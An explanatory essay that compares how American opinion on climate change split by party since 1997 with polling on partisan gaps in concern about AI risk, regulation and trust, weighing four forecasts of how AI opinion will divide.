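# Does the History of Climate Polarization Predict a Party Split over AI Risk?

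## How American opinion on climate change divided by party

In the United States, a person's view of climate change is now a good guide to how they vote. In 1997, 46% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans told the polling firm Gallup that the effects of global warming had already begun. By March 2026, the figures were 82% and 28%, according to Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.*

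Forecasters disagree about whether opinion on artificial intelligence (AI) will split by party as opinion on climate change did. As with climate change, experts warn of harms from AI, ranging from job loss to human extinction, and most voters cannot check these warnings. Whether the climate case is a good guide depends on how far the parties moved apart, when they did so, and whose views changed.

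### How a scientific question became a party question

Protecting nature was once a cause for both parties. In *Climate-Change Views*, a 2008 review of Gallup's polling, the sociologist Riley Dunlap recalls that Republicans took pride in Theodore Roosevelt's national parks and Democrats in the New Deal's soil conservation programs, while Richard Nixon worked with a Democratic Congress and signed several of the country's main environmental laws. Ronald Reagan's administration broke with this in the 1980s by calling environmental regulation a burden. After Republicans won the House of Representatives in 1994, the parties' votes in Congress visibly diverged. The public was much slower to divide. From the early 1970s to the mid-1990s, support for higher environmental spending was typically only about 10 points higher among Democrats than among Republicans.

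Few Americans had heard of global warming before the hot summer of 1988, the political scientist Deborah Guber writes in *A Cooling Climate for Change* (2013). She compared Gallup polls from 1990, 2000 and 2010. In 1990, Democrats, independents and Republicans gave virtually the same answers when Gallup asked how much they worried about each of six environmental problems, including global warming. Guber added up each person's six answers to get a worry score from 0 to 18, then estimated the gap between a liberal Democrat and a conservative Republican of the same age, education, income, race and sex. The gap was about 1 point in 1990, 2.1 in 2000 and 4.5 in 2010.

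An early partisan split appeared within a few months in 1997. That autumn President Bill Clinton and Vice President Al Gore pressed the case for action before the treaty talks in Kyoto, Japan, and many prominent Republicans voiced doubt. Krosnick, Visser and Holbrook, in *American Opinion on Global Warming*, surveyed 688 adults before the debate and a new sample of 725 after it. The share of all Americans who thought the world had been warming barely changed, from 77% to 79%. But the gap between strong partisans grew from 4 points to 17, as the share rose from 72% to 86% among strong Democrats and only from 68% to 69% among strong Republicans. On whether the warming would continue, strong Republicans moved instead, falling from 67% to 55%. These partisan figures are imprecise because strong partisans were only a fraction of already small samples, but later research found the same pattern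 on a larger scale, with the national average staying stable while the two parties moved apart. Egan and Mullin (2017) describe this pattern in *Climate Change*, a review of the polling literature.

Over the next decade, climate change became associated with particular people. Gore ran for president in 2000 calling for urgent action, while his opponent, George W. Bush, questioned the evidence. Gore's documentary *An Inconvenient Truth* came out in 2006, and he shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 2007. When heavy snowstorms hit Washington in February 2010, the Republican senator James Inhofe encouraged his grandchildren to build an igloo on Capitol Hill and name it "Al Gore's new home". One snowstorm is not evidence about a long-term trend, but passers-by could understand the joke without knowing any climate science, as long as they associated the issue with Gore.

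Lawmakers took longer to divide completely by party. In 2009 the House passed a national cap on carbon emissions with tradable permits. More than one in six House Democrats opposed the bill, and it passed only because some Republicans voted for it. It died in the Senate the next year. The next big climate law, the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, passed both chambers on party-line votes. Egan and Mullin (2023), in *US Partisan Polarization on Climate Change*, interpret the contrast as a sign of how cohesive the Democrats had become.

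### The party gap since 1997

The party gap on a survey answer is the percentage of Democrats who give it minus the percentage of Republicans who do, in percentage points. Gallup's question about when the effects of global warming will begin is convenient for measuring this gap because Gallup has asked it since 1997. The figures below are for the answer "already begun".

| Year | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap |
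|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 46% | 47% | −1 |
| 2008 | 76% | 41% | +35 |
| 2016 | 77% | 40% | +37 |
| 2021 | 82% | 29% | +53 |
| 2026 | 82% | 28% | +54 |

The first two rows come from Dunlap, the third from Demo Memo's blog post *The Growing Partisan Divide on Climate Change* (2021), the fourth from Gallup (2021), and the last from Gallup's 2026 report.

The gap between the parties widened almost entirely in two periods, the first led by Democrats and the second by Republicans. Between 1997 and 2008 Democrats rose 30 points and Republicans fell 6, so Democrats accounted for five-sixths of that growth. Between 2016 and 2021 Republicans fell 11 points and Democrats rose 5. Hardly anything has changed since. Over the whole period Democrats moved 36 points and Republicans 19, so Republicans turning away from the science explains only the smaller part of the split.

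The gap between the parties widened from 34 points in 2008 to 41 in 2010 and returned to 34 by 2016, according to *The Political Divide on Climate Change* (Dunlap, McCright and Yarosh, 2016). The Republican figure fell from 42% in 2008 to 29% in 2010, during the first two years of Barack Obama's presidency, then recovered to 41% by 2016. These figures count independents who lean towards a party as members of it, which shifts the levels a little. The 1997 gap, for example, comes out at +4.

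Which party moved more also depends on the question. Republicans moved more when Gallup asked whether the news exaggerates the seriousness of global warming. The share of Republicans who thought so rose from 34% in 1997 to 59% in 2008, while the share of Democrats fell from 23% to 18%. (The 2008 gap, Democrats minus Republicans, was −41 points because agreement with this item signals doubt.) Even two polls from the same month can disagree about the size of the divide. In Gallup's March 2026 survey, 90% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans attributed rising temperatures mainly to human activity, a gap of 62 points. Pew Research Center's *Americans Are Increasingly Pessimistic About Avoiding the Worst Effects of Climate Change* (2026) is based on interviews with 3,524 adults that same month. Its gap on human causes was 54 points, with 21% of Republicans agreeing, according to NCSE's *The latest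 Pew Research Center survey on climate change* (2026). Pew groups people who lean toward a party with that party's members, and it also offers "no solid evidence" of warming and "not sure" as answers. These choices may explain some of the eight-point difference, and similar choices could distort a comparison between a climate gap and an AI gap.

### Changing minds, changing parties

Political scientists distinguish partisan sorting, a growing match between people's party and their view on an issue, from polarization, the movement of opinion towards opposed extremes. Either can happen without the other.

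In a hypothetical town of 100 Democrats and 100 Republicans, 60 Democrats and 40 Republicans worry about the climate, a party gap of 20 points. If 20 unworried Democrats start to worry and 20 worried Republicans stop, 80 Democrats and 20 Republicans are worried, and the gap is 60 points.

The same gap could arise without anyone changing their mind, if 20 unworried Democrats became Republicans and 20 worried Republicans became Democrats. The Democrats would again have 80 worried members out of 100 and the Republicans 20, a gap of 60. A pollster who drew a fresh sample each year could not tell the two histories apart. In both, the town has sorted by party, but 100 of its 200 residents still worry, and nobody need have become more extreme. Polarization would require the worried to become very worried and the unworried completely dismissive, which could happen even if the gap stayed at 20.

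The political scientist Morris Fiorina, in *The Political Parties Have Sorted*, argues that most of the change in the American public since the 1970s has been sorting. He adds a third way sorting can happen, in which older voters with mixed views die and younger voters with more consistent views replace them, even if no individual changes. *What If the Pundits Are Right After All* (2013), a reply to an earlier version of his argument, counters that Americans became more polarized as they became better sorted, and that both changes are part of one process.

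Researchers have to interview the same people twice to find out whether they changed their views or their party. For general ideology, Matthew Levendusky studied Americans whose party and ideology came into line between 1994 and 1996. Three-quarters had changed their ideological label, 9% had changed party and 16% had changed both. On climate, *What Causes People to Change Their Opinion About Climate Change* (Palm, Lewis and Feng, 2017) followed about 9,500 people from 2010 to 2014. Some 65% gave the same answer both times, 17% grew more concerned and 18% grew more skeptical. Those who changed tended to move closer to others in their party. Hot summers and droughts made very little difference.

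That suggests people changed their minds more than they changed parties, though they didn't always move towards their party's position. The Voter Study Group, a survey project that interviewed the same 3,693 people about climate in 2011 and 2019, found that 41% of Republicans had changed their answer on whether climate change is happening, against 12% of Democrats. But the Republican changes nearly cancelled out, with 19% moving towards belief and 22% away from it. In the project's full samples, the party gap on that question was 47 points in 2011 and 46 in 2019. The parties did grow further apart on how serious the problem was. Among people who thought climate change at least possible, the gap on calling it a "very serious" problem widened from 44 points to 62, mostly because the Democratic figure rose from 54% to 78%.

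Climate opinion seems to have polarized as well as sorted, at least recently. Gallup's question on climate worry has four possible answers, from "a great deal" to "not at all". The share of Americans who chose either extreme rose from 56% in 2016 to 67% in 2026.

### Five proposed drivers

Scholars have offered many explanations, and five of them could plausibly carry over to AI.

Most accounts put leaders' cues first. An elite cue is a signal from a politician or other prominent figure that followers or opponents use to decide which side to take. A cue from the other party, called an out-party cue, can push people towards the opposite view. Guber suspects that Gore's campaigning both drew attention to climate change and hardened Republican opposition.

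Cutting emissions also directly threatens a few large industries, and Egan and Mullin point out that the jobs and places that depend on those industries are disproportionately Republican. Fossil-fuel companies spent decades working with the conservative movement against regulation.

Partisan media let people hear mainly their own side. *The Politicization of Climate Change and Polarization in the American Public's Views* (McCright and Dunlap, 2011) describes a liberal who follows MSNBC and Al Gore and a conservative who follows other channels and public figures. Both may feel well informed about the climate yet have learned opposite things.

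Populist framing presents an issue as a conflict between ordinary people and a self-serving elite. In 2009 the Tea Party, a conservative protest movement with wealthy backers, turned anger at the government against climate legislation. Scientists and international bodies were easy to portray as part of the elite too.

Issue ownership is a lasting public belief that one party cares more about a problem or handles it better. Nixon's record shows that Republicans could once claim the environment as one of their issues. When voters think of an issue as belonging to the Democrats, a Republican who takes it up can seem to be supporting the other party's cause, as Senator John McCain did when he sponsored climate bills in the 2000s.

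These causes are hard to separate. Gore was a source of cues, a symbol of Democratic ownership of the issue and a favorite target of talk radio. Charles and David Koch, whose fortune came partly from oil, helped to fund the Tea Party, so industry money and populist anger arrived together. Because all five causes predict the same split, they can fit the climate history very well without showing which of them produced it.

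### What it would take to predict

Fitting the past is easy, and a driver needs to do three harder things before it predicts anything about AI.

Whatever caused the climate split must have come before it. The table shows that the gap had reached 35 points by March 2008, a year before the first Tea Party protests, so that movement cannot have started the split, though it may have widened or prolonged it. Americans were also sorting by party on many subjects in those years, so some climate gap would probably have appeared anyway. But in 2010 Gallup asked about nearly a dozen other national problems, from health care to terrorism, and Guber found the parties further apart on global warming than on any of them. A good explanation has to explain why the climate gap was larger, and be consistent with the parties never dividing over some other risks.

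The driver of the climate split must also be present for AI, and in the same form. The climate split depended on an industry allied with one party, so heavy lobbying by AI companies would not be enough to reproduce the pattern if the money went to both parties.

Finally, the driver has to predict both the size and the direction of the AI gap correctly. Direction is the stricter test, because a theory that predicts a split but not which party will be more worried has a fair chance of looking right whatever happens. Several of the five drivers could make either party more worried, depending on who speaks first and who owns the companies. A forecast also has to specify how large the gap should be by a given date, or it can't be proved wrong. Nine years after global warming reached the general public, the gap on Gallup's question was still about zero, and eleven years after that it was 35 points.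 A small gap on AI today is therefore consistent with either a later split like the one over climate or no split at all.

The comparison must also be between similar questions. AI risk opinion here means what the public believes about harms from AI, not whether it supports regulation or trusts the regulators. This distinction has mattered in environmental polling. Guber cites work from 1998 in which liberals and conservatives worried about the environment about equally and differed only over policy, where the questions involved taxes and government spending.

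Worry about global warming seems to depend partly on who is in power. Gallup's *A Steady Six in 10 Say Global Warming's Effects Have Begun* reports that the share of Democrats who worried a great deal about it rose from 57% in 2016 to 66% in 2017, after Donald Trump took office, and reached 78% in 2020. The share fell back to 68% at the start of Joe Biden's presidency. Gallup suggests that Democrats feared for climate policy under Trump and relaxed somewhat under Biden. If that is right, part of any rise in Democrats' worry about AI under a Republican president could be distrust of the administration, and might fade when it leaves office.

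## Four forecasts of how opinion on AI will divide

Writers on the politics of AI have made four main forecasts. The climate forecast is that the parties will divide over AI as they did over global warming. The cross-cutting forecast is that AI will split each party. The absorption forecast is that most voters will add AI to the list of things their side already supports or opposes. The choice forecast is that the outcome will depend on how politicians define the problem and which laws they propose. Hardly any of these writers say how large a party gap to expect or by when, so readers mostly have to work out what polls should show under each forecast.

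### The climate forecast

For its 2017 article *Could robots make us even more polarized?*, the news site Axios asked two professors whether robots and AI would become political issues, as vaccines and electric cars already had. Hans Noel, a political scientist at Georgetown University, thought it quite likely. New issues "usually get drawn into partisan or ideological debates", he said, "or else they remain unexciting to everyone".

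Noel's remark allows for AI never dividing the parties, but only if nobody cares much about it. Once an issue matters, each party has a reason to react to the other. *How AI Could Drive the 2026 Midterm Elections* (2025) describes an early case. When the Trump administration pushed AI into government offices, a large bloc of Democrats in Congress opposed its plans, although they said they supported lawful uses of the technology.

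*AI safety can't afford a second cause*, a 2026 essay on the web forum LessWrong, compares AI with climate change. Climate campaigners appealed to widely shared concerns, such as children's futures and polar bears, but the issue still became partisan. The essay blames industry lobbying and the campaigners' remedies, which resembled things the left already liked, such as regulation and international agreements. Activists also took up unrelated causes, and wavering Republicans concluded that backing climate action meant backing those causes too. The essay calls bipartisanship "an unstable equilibrium", because opponents of action gain by breaking it and supporters must keep working to maintain it. In the AI debate, "regulate tech companies" already sounds left-wing and "beat China" sounds right-wing.

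It is less clear which party will worry more. Noel wouldn't guess, and neither would the other professor, Dan Kahan of Yale, whose data showed slightly more concern about AI among conservatives. Later writers mostly expect Democrats to worry more. *AI Politics Polarization and Chaos*, another LessWrong essay, argues that AI will first threaten professionals, office workers and students, who lean left. It expects business owners to save on wages and manual workers to get cheap medical and legal help. But manual workers may also fear for their jobs. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, quote a truck driver in rural Minnesota whose main worry is losing his job to self-driving trucks.

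If the climate forecast is right, Democrats should worry more about AI than Republicans do, and the gap should grow as AI matters more to people when they vote. It should also outlast the Trump presidency. A modest gap in 2026 would fit the forecast, since the climate gap also opened slowly. The forecast would fail if AI became a leading issue for several elections and Democrats and Republicans were still equally worried about it.

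Some experimental evidence points towards that failure. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* tested rival political messages about AI's economic effects in several countries. The messages shifted policy preferences in the expected directions but made people less willing to take political action and less likely to support extreme petitions. Politicians may therefore gain less from fighting over AI than they did from fighting over earlier economic shocks. However, such experiments usually measure a first reaction, whereas Americans heard about climate change from their party's leaders for decades.

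### The cross-cutting forecast

Axios' *AI scrambles the political map*, from August 2026, advised readers not to expect clean party platforms on AI before the midterm elections. A party can't easily take a side on AI if half its supporters are on the other side, and the article describes this problem in both parties. In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul, a centrist Democrat, ordered a one-year pause on new data centers, the warehouses of computers that AI runs on. Kristen Gonzalez, a progressive state senator, is touring the state, including its Republican areas, to press Hochul to go further. On the right, activists with roots in the Tea Party are protesting against data centers through a group called Humans First, which people close to the White House disown. Progressives in Congress also hope to join libertarian Republicans in limiting surveillance.

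In *AIPolitics 18* (2026), the political scientist Kyle Saunders maps these factions. He puts Senators Bernie Sanders and Elizabeth Warren among the Democrats hostile to AI, and the investor Reid Hoffman among those who favor it. The Republican critics include Senator Josh Hawley and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. Vice President JD Vance and the investors Marc Andreessen and Peter Thiel are on the industry's side. The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right* describes the most pro-industry faction on the right as the smallest, but rich and close to power.

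This is awkward for Republican leaders. *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026) argues that Trump's order against state AI laws served economic elites at the expense of the populist voters his party claims to represent. Critics in the two parties agree more about who is to blame than about what to do, so they may protest together but fail to agree on a bill. Lina Khan, who led the Federal Trade Commission under Joe Biden, fought company mergers, while Hawley's bills have dealt with TikTok and the legal immunity of online platforms.

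If AI is a cross-cutting issue, one that divides each party internally more than it divides the parties from each other, polls in 2026 and later should show a small gap between the parties, and which party is more worried should vary from question to question.

A small gap between the parties isn't enough to make an issue cross-cutting, though. If 80% of Democrats and 80% of Republicans want humans to stay in control of AI, there is no gap, but there is also little disagreement within either party. This is consensus, which a political leader could still break. A cross-cutting issue would split each party more like 55% to 45%. Ortutay and Sanders report in October 2026 that worries about AI cross party lines, but they are describing something closer to consensus.

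Most of the evidence for the cross-cutting forecast concerns politicians, donors and activists, whose divisions may not match those among voters. When House Democrats split over the 2009 climate bill, the two parties' voters were already far apart on climate.

### The absorption forecast

Saunders says that his map describes political insiders and that its meaning for voters is much less clear. He made a different forecast for voters in January 2026 and repeated it in a later essay: "AI will sort into partisan politics the same way trade and immigration did." In his view, existing coalitions took on those two issues, and neither issue created new ones.

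By May, however, he had published his map and claimed in its title that AI had "bisected" the country's main political divide. The economist Arnold Kling disagrees, arguing in *Comments on Kyle Saunders* that most people have a social identity first and get their politics from it. He thinks only the college-educated core of the Democratic Party cares strongly about AI, because AI threatens the value of a degree. He expects these Democrats to add hostility to AI to what he calls the "Omnicause", alongside opposition to Trump, to the immigration agency ICE and to Israel. He predicts that delegates to the 2028 Democratic convention will boo anyone who speaks up for AI, while Republican delegates will listen politely to either side.

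Saunders, in *AIPolitics 19*, conceded the point about ordinary voters but still argues that AI creates a new divide among donors, staffers and policy specialists. Hoffman and Bernie Sanders were on the same side in the 2024 election but disagree sharply on AI, while parts of the labor left and the populist right now have a common enemy. Most voters aren't divided this way, because they rank AI well below inflation, immigration, health care, abortion and crime. They adopt their side's position, so a Democrat who has never thought about AI may distrust it simply because Elon Musk sells it.

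Saunders describes two routes by which the insiders' fight could still reach voters. The first is resentment among people who see their degree as part of who they are. They feel insulted when a machine makes it worth less, and no politician can bargain that away. The second is anger over electricity bills, water and local data centers, which so far has been more rural and Republican. He also borrows a possible trigger from the political economist Andy Hall, a rise in unemployment of about two percentage points with a clear story that AI caused it. Saunders points out that the story may never be clear, since a recession always has several possible causes.

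Saunders admits a weakness in the credential argument. Older, white Democrats are the most hostile to AI, while younger Democrats with degrees, who seem to have more to lose, are slightly more favorable. Another test would be to compare Democrats and Republicans with similar jobs and education. *The Politics of AI* finds that differences in jobs and education account for the parties' different use of AI, but that a small gap between the parties in fear of losing one's job has appeared since 2025. A reader of Kling's post disputed his claim that only educated Democrats care about AI, citing polling in which Republicans and Democrats were about equally likely to be more concerned than excited. Kling could reasonably reply that it is easy to express worry in a poll, and that few of these people will vote on the issue.

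If the absorption forecast is right, Democrats should be more worried than Republicans in 2026, with the widest gap in the share who call the risks very serious. A person's view of AI should be easy to guess from their view of Trump. The gap could open even while AI stays near the bottom of voters' priorities. In *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*, Dolan (2026) reports one sign of absorption, a survey in which beliefs about AI's economic effects already tended to follow existing political divides.

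Later, anger over credentials would widen the gap between the parties by making Democrats more worried, while anger over electricity bills would narrow or even reverse it by making Republicans more worried. An argument that allows both outcomes is hard to disprove, so Saunders said what would make him give up the idea of a new divide among voters. If one of the triggers arrives and voters still don't sort by their view of AI within an election cycle or two, he will accept that the quarrel was only among donors.

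He also raises an older dispute about whether American voters adopt the positions their party's leaders choose or move to the party that already matches their beliefs. Saunders has long argued that they do the second at least as often. The AI gap could flip quickly under a new president if voters follow leaders, but it should be steadier if they follow their own commitments about technology and regulation.

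### The choice forecast

In *How New Issues Become Polarized* (2026), Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff note that AI is vague enough for politicians to treat it as a problem of privacy, policing, jobs, education or national defense. The parties already disagree about some of these subjects much more than others. Based on a study of state legislators and their early AI laws, the paper identifies four "partisan triggers" that can turn a shared concern into a party fight.

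One trigger is how the problem is defined. Legislators from both parties can worry about a "black box" that nobody can inspect, but they tend to split when the complaint is that AI worsens racial discrimination. A second is the policy tool. Republicans will often accept a rule that companies must tell people when they use AI, but resist one that requires reports to a government agency. A third is who takes part in the debate. Legislators divide along the usual party lines when civil rights groups face business lobbyists, but academics, or an established industry that AI threatens, can win over some Republicans.

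The last trigger is the policy subsystem, political scientists' term for the officials, interest groups and habits around one area of policy. Since AI could belong to many subsystems, its advocates can look for the most favorable one, which Jacobson and colleagues call "subsystem shopping". They expect this to become harder, and cooperation less likely, as AI settles into areas identified with one party, lobbyists become better organized and strict rules replace mild ones.

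The climate record can also support this forecast. Jeffrey Heninger, in AI Impacts' *Advice for Activists from the History of Environmentalism* (2024), argues that the party split over the environment was not inevitable. *Environmentalism's Partisanship* summarizes his case that in the 1980s and early 1990s, climate scientists and environmentalists sought Democratic allies and neglected Republicans who were still willing to listen, which left an opening for fossil-fuel companies. *A Review of "Why Did Environmentalism Become Partisan?"* finds critical flaws in the report and says that an academic conference should have rejected it. Heninger's argument depends on a judgment about what Republicans would have done if environmentalists had chosen different alliances, which nobody can test.

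If the choice forecast is right, the party gap should vary widely between questions, even within one survey. It should be small on broad dangers and large when a question mentions racial bias or a new government agency. It should also be larger on policy than on the harms themselves. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) found that pattern among officials in 2022 and 2023. A Politico poll in September 2026 looks similar. Goddard (2026) reports in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* that 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. They split over whether to slow down and risk falling behind other countries, and Trump's voters in particular wanted to keep the lead.

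Either party could be more worried about AI, depending on the issue. Democrats will probably worry more about AI in policing, but Republicans might worry more about chatbots censoring conservatives. The gap between the parties will probably widen only where politicians keep provoking partisan reactions. State laws on companion chatbots, which act as a friend or partner, are an encouraging case because both parties have backed them. Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026) reports that six states under full Democratic control and eight under full Republican control passed these or similar laws in 2026.

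This forecast risks explaining any result after the fact with "it depends". It would count against the forecast if the gap between the parties were about the same on every question, or if the parties divided over bills whose sponsors had avoided every trigger.

### Where the forecasts disagree

The size of the party gap alone can't show which of the four forecasts is right. In September 2026, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). This gap counts against the cross-cutting forecast if other questions show a similar one, but it is consistent with each of the other three.

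The timing of a party split over AI would help distinguish the climate forecast from the absorption forecast. Noel's argument implies that the parties divide over AI because it has become important. Saunders and Kling think voters can adopt their side's view of AI without caring much about it. A wide partisan gap on AI while voters still rank it near the bottom of their concerns would support Saunders and Kling's view.

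The forecasts also differ over what would happen if a Democratic president embraced the AI companies. If Democrats distrust AI mainly because of Trump and Musk, Republicans might then become the more worried party. If the partisan gap instead rests on a lasting alliance between the industry and the Republican Party, as the climate gap did, it should survive longer, though such a president would put that alliance in doubt.

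The deepest disagreement is over whether anyone can prevent a split. National polls are a poor test, because if the parties divide, a believer in the choice forecast can always say that politicians chose badly. The states are a better test, because their legislatures define AI differently and try different rules. If the climate forecast is right, party fights should spread to most states as AI grows more important, however carefully sponsors word their bills.

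## How large the party gaps on AI risk are, and how they have moved

The size of the party gap on AI risk, and sometimes its direction, has depended on the question. Pollsters have asked Americans whether AI worries them, whether it could end humanity, whether it will take their jobs and whether the government should restrain it. The gaps have also changed fast enough that a correct claim about them in 2025 could be wrong a year later.

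### General concern

Pew has the longest record. Since 2021 it has asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The share of all adults who said they were more concerned rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in the summer of 2023, as ChatGPT became famous, and has hardly changed since.

Republicans were at first more concerned about AI than Democrats, by about 15 points in both 2021 and 2023 according to Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing*. Mahoning Matters' *Divided Americans agree on one issue — AI — for the first time* (2025) gives the exact 2023 figures as 59% of Republicans and 46% of Democrats, a party gap of −13. By June 2025 the parties were nearly even, with 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats concerned, as Anderson and Bishop (2025) report in *Republicans, Democrats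 now equally concerned about AI in daily life*.

The share of Democrats who were worried had risen sharply over those four years, from 31% in 2021. But between 2023 and 2025 the gap shifted by 14 points, and 9 of those came from Republicans becoming less concerned.

Tech Brew called the 2025 result a rare consensus. The parties could equally have been crossing, with concern rising among Democrats and falling among Republicans, and a single survey can't show which was happening. When Pew asked the question again on June 22–28, 2026, 52% of adults were more concerned than excited. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) breaks that result down by age but not by party. The national figure can't replace a party breakdown, because between 2023 and 2025 it fell by only two points while the party gap moved by 14. Similarly, national opinion on global warming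 stood still in 1997 while strong partisans moved apart.

Two features of Pew's question limit what it can show about opinion on AI risk. First, the wording changed after 2021. According to Pew Research Center (2026), respondents that year read a short description of AI as computer programs that learn human tasks, such as recognizing speech. The new wording could account for some of the rise in concern since then, although it would not easily explain why concern rose so much more among Democrats than Republicans. Second, respondents weigh their concern against their excitement. Someone who expects the same harms as before, but no longer expects much good from AI, will move from "equally" to "more concerned". This has probably happened to quite a few people, since the share of Americans who were more excited than concerned halved from 18% in 2021 to 9% in 2026.

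### Human extinction

YouGov asks a narrower question about how concerned people are that AI will end the human race. In April 2023, 46% of 20,810 adults were very or somewhat concerned, according to YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023). When YouGov asked 1,989 adults that November, 43% were.

YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares 2023 with September 2026. Concern rose from 42% to 61% among liberals and went from 45% to 44% among conservatives. The gap, liberals minus conservatives, therefore moved from −3 to +17 points, and the rise among liberals accounts for 19 points of that 20-point change.

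This resembles the first phase of the climate split, which Democrats led, but not the recent history of general concern about AI, where Republicans moved more. Conservatives are about as worried about extinction from AI as they were in 2023, which fits badly with the idea that they are learning to dismiss AI risk as many came to dismiss climate science.

A comparison of two dates can't show when liberals changed their minds. They may have become steadily more worried as AI improved, or the rise may have begun when Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. The two explanations lead to different predictions for the next Democratic presidency. The baseline is also slightly uncertain, because the national figure differed by three points between April and November 2023.

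The gap between liberals and conservatives will also usually exceed the gap between the parties, because many Democrats and some Republicans call themselves moderates. Suppose that half of Democrats are liberals, three-quarters of Republicans are conservatives, and everyone else in both parties is a moderate. If 50% of moderates are concerned, then 55.5% of Democrats and 45.5% of Republicans are concerned overall, so a 17-point gap by ideology corresponds to a 10-point gap by party.

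These proportions are invented, but they are close to the results of a real poll. YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* reports that 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned in March 2026 that a technology would end humanity, a party gap of +9 points. The question covered any technology, including nuclear weapons and engineered viruses, so it is only a rough guide to views of AI.

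### Dislike of AI and fear for jobs

Several polls in the spring of 2026 asked whether people liked AI. The Greek Courier (2026), a blog, reposted the results of one conducted from February 27 to March 3. In that poll, 56% of Democrats and 33% of Republicans viewed AI negatively, a gap of 23 points. Another 33% of Republicans viewed it positively.

Fox News polled 1,001 registered voters in April. Balara (2026), in *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*, reports that 61% of Democrats had an unfavorable opinion of AI, while 53% of Republicans had a favorable one. At most 47% of Republicans could have had an unfavorable opinion, so the gap between the parties was at least 14 points. Independents were more negative than either party, with 64% unfavorable. Republicans were the outliers in this poll, and those who identified with Trump's MAGA movement were the most favorable of all,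 at 57%.

People can dislike AI without thinking it dangerous, for example because of fake pictures or because of who owns the companies. But Fox also asked voters whether AI helps or hurts in six areas, from privacy to American competitiveness. In every area, Democrats said "hurts" more often than "helps" by a double-digit margin. Among all voters, 38% said AI helps American competitiveness and 32% said it hurts.

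Gaps are smaller when people are asked about their own working lives. In an Axios Harris poll that The Washington Times (2026) reported in May, 40% of Democrats and 32% of Republicans expected AI to harm their career opportunities or wages. *The Politics of AI*, by Nicholas Bloom and Christos Makridis, uses a Gallup panel of workers who were asked a stricter question, how likely it was that technology or AI would eliminate their job within five years. In 2024 and 2025, 14.1% of Democrats and 13.1% of Republicans said this was somewhat or very likely, a difference that could easily have been chance. *The Politics of AI* puts the gap at 4.2 points by the first quarter of 2026.

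Far fewer people fear for their own jobs than for other people's. In Pew's June 2026 survey, 71% of adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs in the country over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. People know something about their own work, so they may rely less on their party's views when judging how AI will affect it. That would help to explain why the party gap reached 24 points in September 2026, when YouGov asked how serious the risks of AI are overall. Independents, at 45% "very serious", were closer to Democrats than to Republicans.

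### Support for regulation and trust in the regulator

In 2023, Republicans were more worried than Democrats about AI but also more wary of regulating it. That summer, they were 13 points more likely than Democrats to be more concerned than excited about AI. Pew reported in August that two-thirds of respondents worried that government rules on generative AI would not go far enough. According to Governing (2023), 39% of Republicans worried instead that the rules would go too far, compared with a quarter of Democrats.

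Majorities of both parties have nevertheless supported particular rules. In December 2025, *Views of AI and data centers* (Russell, Smith and Cousens) found similar support for more regulation across parties, while views of AI differed most by gender and age. In an AI Policy Institute poll of 1,007 likely voters on June 10–11, 2026, 76% of Democrats, 64% of Republicans and 63% of independents supported a formal government review of the most advanced models before their release (Star-Telegram, *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?*). A week earlier, Trump had signed an order asking developers to submit their models voluntarily, so most Republicans supported a firmer policy than their own president's.

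*Artificial intelligence agency and safety rules have overwhelming support, poll shows* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes a July survey that found strong support in both parties for a federal agency to regulate AI. This fits poorly with the choice forecast, in which a new agency is one of the things most likely to divide the parties. But the forecast is based on how state legislators behave, and voters may not share their instincts.

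The party gap is larger when people are asked whether the government has done enough. In a 2026 survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania, majorities across party lines said it had not, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Americans are increasingly concerned about AI*. ScienceBlog's *Most Americans think AI will make their lives worse* reports that 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans said the government had done too little. This 24-point gap is twice the gap on pre-release review. Part of the difference is probably that answering "too little" criticizes whoever is in office, whereas a Republican who wants stricter rules can support a review process without finding fault with Trump.

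Opinions have moved most on whether the government can regulate AI effectively. Pew asked people how confident they were of this in 2024 and again in February 2026, when it surveyed 5,119 adults (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*). The share of Democrats with little or no confidence rose from 54% to 74%, while the share of Republicans fell from 70% to 61%. The gap, measured as Democrats minus Republicans, went from −16 to +13 percentage points.

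The obvious explanation is the change of president. Joe Biden was in office for the 2024 survey and Trump for the 2026 one, and both times the party out of power was more distrustful. The parties had already switched places by March 2025, two months into Trump's second term and before most of his administration's AI policy existed, when 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. That question was worded differently from Pew's confidence question, so the two can't be joined into one series. In the same survey, 54% of Democrats trusted the European Union to regulate AI, so they evidently doubted their own government more than they doubted that a government could regulate AI.

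Some Democrats may instead have disliked the policies the administration went on to adopt, which would still tie their distrust to the president. A Republican with stricter policies could then win some of them back, but if they were reacting to the president himself or his party, only an election would do that.

Shifts in confidence in companies are harder to explain by the change of administration in January 2025, because it did not change who runs the companies. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that the share with little or no confidence that American companies will develop and use AI responsibly rose from 59% to 65% among Democrats between 2024 and 2026, and fell from 60% to 53% among Republicans. The national figure was 59% in both years. Partisanship may now affect how people view the companies themselves, or people may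 be judging how closely the government will oversee them.

None of this is strictly opinion about AI risk, but it could affect that opinion. A person who thinks the government will keep AI companies in check has a reason to expect less harm. Republicans' growing confidence in the regulator may therefore have made them less worried, without their learning or deciding anything new about the technology.

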